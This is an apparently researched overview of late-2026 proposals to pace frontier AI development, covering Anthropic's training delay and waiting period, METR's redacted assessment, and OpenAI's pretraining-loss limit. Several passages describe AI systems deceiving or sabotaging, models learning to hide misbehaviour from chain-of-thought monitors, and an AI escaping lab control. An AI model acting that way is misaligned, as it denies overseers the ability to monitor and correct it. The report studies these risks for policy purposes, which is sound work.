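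The rules on risk assessment and blocking go well beyond SB 53, because they would apply before a company used a model internally. The last principle could have the largest effect, since it might stop a training run completely. It is also the hardest to turn into a rule, because capability tests produce scores but there is no agreed scale for alignment. A regulator would have to decide, for instance, whether a model that is 20% better at hacking and half as likely to deceive its users has improved enough in safety to go ahead.

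Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him saying that a federal bill should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with every AI regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points but is much less happy with Amodei's assumption that careful management and moderate caution can make the risks very small.

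### What Anthropic has already slowed

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to at least January 2027. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect its model weights and improve alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during this period. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but it suggests the systems needed the work.

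Anthropic is also moving technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. According to Parekh, dozens had already moved, and more than 100 others, including several senior leads, are now following. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, also reports the larger transfer. If the staff stay in their new jobs, the transfers may slow capability research for longer than postponing the training run will.

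Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, which are automatic filters that detect misuse. A release pause protects the public from misuse but does not address recursive self-improvement, because the company can still use an unreleased model for its own research. Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which is more relevant to that problem.

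Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he describes the measures as experiments, and Anthropic decides when they end. He said the company would extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, but gave no test that an outsider could apply. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a policy framework on the pace of research, which would be an obvious place to publish such a test.

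### How much a waiting period would slow research

Amodei compares the speed limit to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction in check. When Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for capability research. Staff can use the model for safety and security work immediately.

A waiting period delays a company by less than its full length, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose each new model lets a company do research 20% faster. During a 14-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 11.7 days with the new model, so it loses 2.3 days. In a 60-day wait, it would lose 10 days. The delay is greater when models are improving faster. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose 7 days in the 14-day wait and 30 days in the 60-day wait.

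These losses add up over several generations of models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37. They conclude that the plan in its current form would not delay superintelligence by the year or two that Amodei wants. But their calculation covers only the waiting period, and a strict version of his fifth principle could add much more time.

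Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the offer is hopelessly small. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and at first he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h. After the second essay, he revised that to 85 km/h. He thinks the driver should stop.

Amodei's best reply is that, besides causing delay, the wait gives staff two weeks to look for signs of sabotage or deception before a model can influence its successor. This check is useful because a misaligned model that helps write training code could pass on its flaws. But two weeks is very little time for such an investigation. The Straits Times notes that Anthropic's wait is much shorter than the one its chief executive recommends for everyone, and reports that the company may lengthen it over time.

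A legal version would also need protection against gaming:

- **Small steps:** a company could release frequent minor upgrades internally, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last.
- **Unfinished models:** if the clock starts when training ends, researchers could use a model while it is still in training.
- **Relabelled research:** a model that makes training code more secure may also make it faster, and staff could call the work safety research.

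Legislators could close the first gap by comparing each model with the best one that has already completed a wait, so that small gains accumulate. They could close the second by banning any use of a partly trained model in capability research. Closing the third would require someone to examine what the model did. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests that detailed logs of a company's computing could help verify a waiting period, and an embedded evaluator could check samples of the work.

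### The leaked bill

In October, between the two essays, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government would have had to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk in order to block it. The bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence and would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

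The word "imminent" would cause trouble in practice. A newly trained model on a company's servers may pose no immediate danger, but it could become dangerous within hours if someone steals it or gives it control of other systems. By the time the government could prove that a catastrophe was close, it might be too late to get an order. Judicial review would still make it harder for a president to block a company's models out of spite. Congress could keep that protection by letting regulators block a model first and then giving the company a quick appeal.

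The November principles are stricter. They call for licensed evaluators with power to block both releases and internal training, and they leave states free to go further in most areas. It is too early to judge Anthropic's position without the revised bill, because a principle such as "power to block" can become much narrower once lawyers write the test for using it.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

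The best evidence on how outside checking works comes from METR's assessment, published on 5 November, of how much AI was accelerating AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks from 12 August. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

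METR started from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

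Other ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible explanation is that earlier scores understated the abilities of Anthropic's models, making the recent rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do.

METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the additional speed, AI assistance alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes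 that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The evidence doesn't support much confidence in that date, because most of it comes from tasks with clear answers, and choosing which research to pursue is not that kind of task.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted information. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

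These terms look much broader than the "narrow redactions" in Anthropic's October announcement, and they fit poorly with a right to publish without editorial control. METR began the assessment a month before Amodei made his commitment, so later reports may be more open.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Data proving that a company has doubled its research speed may also reveal how it did so, and publishing them could make the race worse. But a company could use the same reason to hide almost any evidence of dangerous progress, and outsiders cannot tell which redactions were necessary.

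### What the outsiders found

Even so, METR's access revealed uncertainty that Anthropic had not published. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The public statement was literally true, but it misled readers about how close the company was to a factor of two.

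In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company has reasons to delay such a judgement, since crossing a threshold can bring new obligations.

Amodei had anticipated the problem. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes his admission that, however long Anthropic's safety reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". METR's work limited that discretion. The public now knows that important evidence exists, roughly what kind it is, and that a second group has read it and reached a somewhat more worrying conclusion.

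Access on this scale still leaves gaps. METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Two and a half people also cannot follow everything in a company with about 5,600 staff listed on LinkedIn in July. A team that size can examine one question well, but it probably could not also verify a waiting period, look for hidden training runs and investigate incidents.

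### Are the evaluators independent?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's comparison with banking leaves out why bank supervision works. The government requires banks to have supervisors on site, and a bank that ignores them may face large fines. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

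One of Karpf's concerns is evaluators' pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply for those jobs, and may hesitate to offend a future employer. If evaluators earn as much as Anthropic's staff, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

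METR's November reports are evidence against the strongest version of this objection, since a captured evaluator probably wouldn't have published a review suggesting that its host had crossed a warning threshold. But the reports don't address Gyges's point about authority, because METR could only report its findings, while Anthropic could decide how to respond, what to make public, and whether to invite METR back.

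The banking comparison also helps explain why the redactions matter. Bank examiners keep most of their findings secret too, but the public can tolerate that because the examiners can order a bank to change its behaviour. An evaluator without such powers has to rely on publicity, so it loses most of its influence if the company can redact the evidence. Congress could solve this either by limiting redactions or by giving a regulator the full reports and the power to act on them. The second option would better protect trade secrets.

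OpenAI has adopted a similar system. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Using four organisations makes it harder for a company to pressure all of them, but it may also mean that none sees enough to notice a problem that spans several teams. Anthropic also plans to use evaluators from more than one organisation, so it will face the same difficulty.

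Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. This advocacy may help evaluators gain access to companies, but they will need a legal right to keep it if a company starts to find them inconvenient.

### Objections from rivals and governments

Within hours of the September essay, rival executives Altman, Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all expressed support, according to Parekh. Huamani reports that Altman qualified his support by saying progress would still be rapid, but "slower than it otherwise could be". Almost any delay would fit that description, so the executives' support doesn't show that their companies would accept the same limit.

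Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia both opposed a coordinated slowdown. Huang and Amodei have long disagreed about China and about open source, which means publishing models for anyone to use. A slowdown might make Nvidia's chips less valuable, which is a reason to examine Huang's arguments carefully but not to dismiss them. A rule written for a few large companies could easily burden developers who publish their models' weights, because these developers cannot control how other people use one model to improve the next.

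Amodei's interests have drawn similar suspicion. Karpf believes he is sincere but observes that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. Anthropic's decision to delay its own training run without waiting for a law is evidence against the most cynical reading, but the conflict of interest remains, and Karpf's conclusion that companies should not design their own regulation holds even if Amodei is sincere.

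President Trump objected to any slowdown. TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* reports him saying that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei would answer that the lead is large enough to allow some caution. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If China kept its pace, a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. A slowdown of a year or two would use up all of it, so Amodei's larger aim depends on tighter export controls or a deal with China.

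The Chinese government gave little sign of wanting such a deal on Amodei's terms. It described the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Amodei had given China grounds for the complaint, since the September essay warned that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the world. A negotiator who says this in public has to persuade the other side that a joint slowdown is not meant to keep it behind. That would be easier if the United States offered to accept the same inspections it wanted in China.

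In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question the emphasis on the pace of AI development. They accept that AI will be transformative and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly society feels the effects, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience is the ability to withstand and recover from harm, for example by securing hospital computers before attackers have better tools.

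They also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration applies to the checkable kind, so it is consistent with both their view and Amodei's. Resilience would be valuable in either case, and a government can start working on it without the agreement of any company or rival state. It offers less protection against an AI system that escapes control inside a laboratory and improves faster than people can repair the systems it attacks. In that case, the extra months Amodei wants would also give people more time to make repairs.

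## OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining loss

In September, Amodei called for limits on the rate of AI progress but did not choose a unit of measurement. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a pretrained model predicts unseen text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests that AI companies track this loss and agree on a level that none of them will go below for now. They could go lower only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Further limits, each with its own milestone, would follow.

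Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. A chain of thought is the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers, and a monitor, usually another AI system, reads it for signs of misbehaviour. Monitoring fails if a model can misbehave without writing anything revealing. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers found that pretrained models with lower loss reason better without written working, and that reinforcement learning and training on AI-generated data can make models better at controlling what they write. Both trends make such failures more likely. The researchers concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor, though they used these abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability.

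The proposal therefore links the limit to a specific danger. If lower loss makes the main monitoring method less reliable, developers have a reason to find a replacement before reducing loss much further.

### How to calculate loss

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". An evaluator gives the model "I really like", looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" and takes the negative natural logarithm. The evaluator does this for each token and averages the results:

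L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | all earlier tokens)

L is the loss and N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

perplexity = e^L

If a model gives "really" a probability of 20%, "like" 50% and "chocolate" 25%, its losses on the three tokens are 1.61, 0.69 and 1.39. These average 1.23, so the perplexity is e^1.23, or about 3.4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 3.4 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

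Pachocki gives his figures as log-perplexity, which is another name for loss.

### Why lower loss usually means a more capable model

Predicting text well often requires understanding it. Suppose a file of code ends with a test that checks what a function returns for the input 17. To give the right answer a high probability, a model has to work out what the function does.

Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, because software can store text in less space if it can predict what comes next. A million tokens of code would take up about 164 kilobytes using a model with a loss of 0.91, and about 137 kilobytes using one with a loss of 0.76. The second model can save that space only if it has learned more of the patterns in the code. Pachocki thinks most other AI techniques harness the intelligence that comes from this process.

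*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) also gives a theoretical argument that reducing a model's loss is equivalent to increasing how much it can write before a judge can tell it isn't human. Each token gives an ideal judge, on average, L − H of evidence, where L is the model's loss and H is the lowest loss that any predictor could reach on that kind of text. If the judge needs a total of K evidence to be sure, the model can write about K/(L − H) tokens before then.

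This argument doesn't predict when particular abilities will appear. Using the scaling trends known in 2024, Liu estimated that a model able to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of global GDP. Yet Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 has started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, so a model evidently doesn't need to imitate a scientist perfectly to do useful science.

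Loss can also rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves this for perplexity, the exponential of loss, which depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Suppose one model answers ten yes-or-no questions correctly, giving the right answer a probability of 60% each time. Its average loss is 0.51. A second model gives the right answer a probability of 95% on nine questions and 10% on the other, which it gets wrong. Its average loss is lower, at 0.28, even though it made a mistake. Large differences in loss between models of the same family are probably a good guide to general ability, but small differences are less reliable.

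### What OpenAI's measurements show

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. According to Weights & Biases, OpenAI used internal code in its work on GPT-4.5 because models trained on huge amounts of internet text have often seen public test questions or close variants, so high scores may reflect memory. OpenAI keeps the test code out of its training data.

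The table shows figures from Pachocki's post, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the perplexity and typical probability they imply. The typical probability, e^−L, is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
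|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | "Further transformative capabilities", not yet known |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased internal model.

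Crossing the window from 0.70 to 0.68 would take about 11 months at the old rate and under 7 weeks at the new one. A company whose best model had a loss of 0.76 would reach the top of the window in 2.7 years at the old rate and about 20 weeks at the new one. If the new rate continues, companies have months to negotiate a first limit, and may have only weeks to study the new capabilities before models leave the window.

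The sudden change may have happened because AI is speeding up research on pretraining, as METR thinks it has sped up research at Anthropic. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have used its accumulated chips for several larger runs in quick succession. If gw is right, some of the 2026 improvement was a one-off, and loss may fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. But Pachocki thinks a similar burst of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027.

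The measurements may also exaggerate the change. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits the test set is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it is. Ord has also pointed out that newer models train more heavily on code, which could make them look unusually good on a test made of code.

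According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indices of AI capability, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, do not show the same break in trend. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so two models could get similar scores on tests that allow long written reasoning even if one predicts text much better than the other. This is only a hypothesis, from a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. If it is correct, a limit on loss would be based on a real difference between models that the indices partly miss, but a sharp fall in loss would not mean an equally sharp rise in what models can do.

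### Comparing models from different companies

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges with his proposal. Loss is hard to compare across companies, it does not correspond to evaluations that a developer can act on, it does not capture advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

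Companies are hard to compare partly because they split text into tokens differently. On the day of the announcement, David Manheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Each of Anthropic's tokens is therefore a smaller piece of text and usually easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to any fixed limit on loss per token.

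The table shows how this can reverse a ranking. Two hypothetical models process the same text of about 1,000 words, or 6,000 bytes (a byte is roughly one English character).

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 1,300 | 1,700 |
| Loss per token | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Total loss on the text | 910 | 935 |
| Loss per byte | 0.152 | 0.156 |

Model B has a far lower loss per token than Model A, but it is slightly worse at predicting the text as a whole. A rule against models with a loss below 0.60 per token would forbid B and allow A, the better predictor.

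Measuring loss per byte fixes this, because the number of bytes does not depend on how a model splits the text:

loss per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / number of bytes

A limit equal to model A's loss of 0.152 per byte would correspond to 0.70 per token for A and 0.535 per token for B. When Manheim objected, three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right about the adjustment, but part of Manheim's complaint was that a company that wants its rivals to accept a common rule shouldn't leave them to point out that the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

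The same issue may affect OpenAI's own chart. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for a change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and generally produces fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Without a correction, progress around 2024 would look slower than it was. This wouldn't explain the acceleration in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

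A rule that applies to several companies also needs a test dataset they can all use. OpenAI's private code would be a poor choice because OpenAI's models may have learned the company's coding style from other files, and OpenAI is unlikely to share the code with competitors. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make a common dataset fairly easily.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some support for this. He measured open-weight models' losses on three mixtures of text dating from after their training data ended: web pages, code and miscellaneous material. The losses correlated strongly, which suggests that Ord's worry about code matters less than it might seem. Losses on individual datasets did not always correlate as strongly, so a regulator should use a broad mixture rather than a single source.

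The third party would have to keep the test text secret and replace it if it leaked. It would then also need to run some older models on the new text, because one set of documents may be harder to predict than another, and changing the test set could otherwise raise or lower the limit by accident.

### Connecting a number to a danger

The second of Pachocki's difficulties is that a safety team can't tell from a loss of 0.69 whether a model can design a virus or hide its intentions. He accepts that he doesn't know what capabilities will emerge between 0.68 and 0.70 or whether companies are testing for them. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

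The proposal tries to work around this problem by using loss as an early warning. Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the window, and how to challenge the safety arguments for them, before anyone uses one. Developers would use loss to decide when to be especially careful, but would need other tests to identify the actual dangers.

Because the floor is unknown, it is harder to know how much each step matters. In Liu's formula, the length of text that a model can write before a judge detects it grows as the model's loss approaches the floor. If the floor for OpenAI's test set is 0.60, reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.69 increases that length by 78%. If the floor is 0.30, the same reduction increases it by only 18%. Limits at equal intervals could therefore allow small gains at first and much larger ones later. If the floor is just below the current level, pretraining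 might also have little room left to improve, in which case a cap would restrict little.

Larsen and colleagues are not very worried about either difficulty, because both concern when to impose a limit and they think the time is now. They consider alignment, security and society's preparations for recursive self-improvement already inadequate. They therefore analyse a simpler version of Pachocki's proposal, in which nobody trains a model with lower loss than existing ones for at least the next few months. A regulator who shared their view would not need to predict what happens at a loss of 0.69, but one who was less worried about current models would need much better evidence linking particular levels of loss to particular dangers.

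### Progress without lower loss

Pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns in post-training. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chart shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which the company released almost three years later. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, mainly because OpenAI had improved post-training and taught its models to reason before answering. If companies had agreed in March 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's loss, the agreement would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

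Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's loss. This keeps the measure focused on the pretrained model, but a company could therefore greatly extend a model's reasoning without getting closer to the limit.

Ivanov estimated how much difference this would make. He fitted a formula to data on 19 open-weight reasoning models, which were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. The formula predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and the loss of its pretrained base model. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight scores overall rose by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

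If this applied to the leading companies, they would progress by about 14 points in two years under a cap, instead of 27. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of AI progress. He adds that this is better than nothing and might even be the right amount of slowing.

The true effect might be smaller, because companies under a cap could move researchers and chips from pretraining to post-training, which would speed up the kind of progress that the cap allowed. It could also be larger, because many open-weight models are trained on the outputs of stronger models and might improve more slowly if those stronger models stopped improving. Ivanov is unsure whether his result would carry over to the leading companies' unpublished models, especially under a cap.

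More seriously, Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably help build even smarter ones despite the cap. They conclude that a lasting slowdown would have to limit more than pretraining loss.

Post-training also weakens the link between pretraining loss and how easily a model can be monitored. OpenAI's researchers found that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write in their chain of thought. A company could therefore stay above the loss limit while its models became harder to monitor, which the milestone is supposed to prevent.

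The limit also needs a rule about where pretraining ends. A company could stop a run at 0.70, then keep training the model on ordinary text and call that post-training. Auditors could catch this by measuring loss after every stage in which the model learns mainly by predicting text, whatever the company calls the stage.

### How a company could cheat

Companies have always tried to lower loss, so past data are little help in judging how well the measure would work under a limit, when a company might want its loss to look high.

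Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but if it gives Z a probability of zero, one Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, which auditors would notice immediately.

A more careful developer could cheat the same way on a smaller scale. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.65 and the lowest loss allowed is 0.70. The developer chooses a punctuation mark that makes up 1% of the tokens in the test and trains the model to give it 1/400 of its usual probability. This adds about 6 to the loss on each of those tokens and about 0.06 to the average. The measured loss rises to 0.71, which is legal, and the developer can reverse the change before using the model.

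Auditors who checked the loss on each type of token would probably catch this too. They would have more trouble if the developer spread the damage across thousands of rare words. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train suspicious models further to bring out abilities the developer has hidden.

Even an honest auditor might find some cases unclear. Larsen and colleagues ask what should happen if a company trains its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, instead of predicting the next token. The model might have a high loss on the standard test even if the company didn't intend to deceive anyone. The same could happen if a company used an unusual tokenizer or training data that worsened predictions in a way that was hard to undo.

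Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, thought companies could easily increase perplexity while barely affecting the capabilities they care about. Manheim agreed that companies could easily sabotage performance on a particular dataset, but thought loss was harder to game than most other plausible measures. Larsen and colleagues consider a loss limit harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because that promise has no concrete measurement.

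### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan welcomed the proposal on 4 December and published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. This was useful because companies rarely share such data. Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to publish the curve a few days earlier, arguing that it is useful to compare models within one company's family even before anyone can compare models from different companies.

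Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He is more doubtful about basing a limit on it, and argues that a complete pacing system would need to make up for its drawbacks. He emphasises that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. He mainly wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but a company's loss figures do not measure how much of its research AI is doing or whether people understand that work.

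Anthropic already tracks measures that are closer to Kaplan's concern than loss is, such as AI's share of its research and how well people oversee its AI agents. But these measures depend on internal records and on judgements about what counts as research, whereas anyone with the model and the test text can recalculate a loss figure.

Kaplan's article also charts the Epoch Capabilities Index, which reflects post-training as well as pretraining. Unlike loss, an index of test scores covers the finished model, but a company can lower its score by putting little effort into the tests. A rule could stop any model that crossed either a loss limit or a capability limit. A company that held loss steady and improved its post-training would eventually reach the capability limit, while one that deliberately did badly on the tests would still have to pass the loss check. Pachocki left room for this by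 proposing limits based on perplexity "and other measurements".

Training compute could remain a third measure, but Kaplan's disclosure about how little compute Anthropic's 2026 models used shows why it is not enough on its own. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking in a personal capacity in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, considers loss a much better measure because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A fixed loss limit does not weaken as pretraining methods improve, as a fixed compute threshold does, because it applies to the result of pretraining however a company achieved it.

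### Why the AI Futures Project still supports a limit

Larsen and colleagues think the proposal would be good, though less good than some alternatives. Even a temporary slowdown would provide more time, and they do not see gaps in the rule as a reason to reject it. Companies would probably notice serious gaming of the rule and could amend the standard. If post-training progress remained too fast, extending an existing agreement would be easier than starting a new one.

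A weak standard could crowd out a stronger one, because companies could point to it as proof that they had dealt with the problem. Larsen and colleagues think the benefit of having any real standard most likely outweighs this risk. That seems right if companies accept from the start that the first limit is incomplete, but less convincing if they present loss as the main measure of safety and then resist adding others.

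Larsen and colleagues are also concerned about overhang. Researchers could keep finding better pretraining methods without using them in a large run, and those methods could leak to other developers or allow a sudden jump when the limit ended. They argue that overhang makes a pause harmful only if the later speed-up outweighs the delay gained, but they would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining methods.

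Stein-Perlman thinks restricting the creation of highly capable models is a fundamentally bad way to slow AI, because companies continue to accumulate better methods, and the slowdown would probably end suddenly if China stole them. Manheim, by contrast, would go further than a limit and stop all training until companies had agreed on rules.

### The missing terms

Pachocki called for an industry standard but did not name an *adjudicator* to measure loss and settle disputes. Larsen and colleagues would support the limit only if a reasonable third party did this. Measuring loss would take little compute. Running a model with a trillion parameters over 10 million tokens takes about 2 × 10^19 operations, the equivalent of 18 hours on one A100 chip at peak speed. The adjudicator would also need access to the pretrained model, which companies seldom share, and enough technical staff to look for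 cheating. Embedded evaluators could do some of this work if their contracts allowed it.

The choice of adjudicator also has legal consequences. A joint promise by competitors not to build better models could face the same antitrust problem as Amodei's plan. Kaplan describes a limit that each company could adopt individually, which would be legally safer but give each company less assurance that its rivals would comply. Government approval of the standard could provide both legal safety and assurance that rivals would comply.

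The *first limit* has no number. Pachocki expects new capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but he did not say that companies should stop there. Any number would need a stated margin of error. An error of 0.01 in measured loss equals about three weeks of progress at the new rate, compared with more than five months at the old one. Companies would also have to decide what to do with a model that was already past the limit when they agreed on it.

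The milestone is the hardest part to specify. "A successor to CoT monitors" could mean a tool that somebody has built, or one that works reliably. A usable version might require the tool to catch a given share of the sabotage attempts that testers plant in a model's work, with few enough false alarms for staff to investigate them all. But a model's own misbehaviour may look different from what testers plant. Stein-Perlman doubts that researchers will soon find a way to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, a strict milestone would halt better pretraining indefinitely at the first limit, while one that companies could meet on schedule might provide little evidence about whether they could safely cross it.

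## Limiting the share of computing power spent on improving AI

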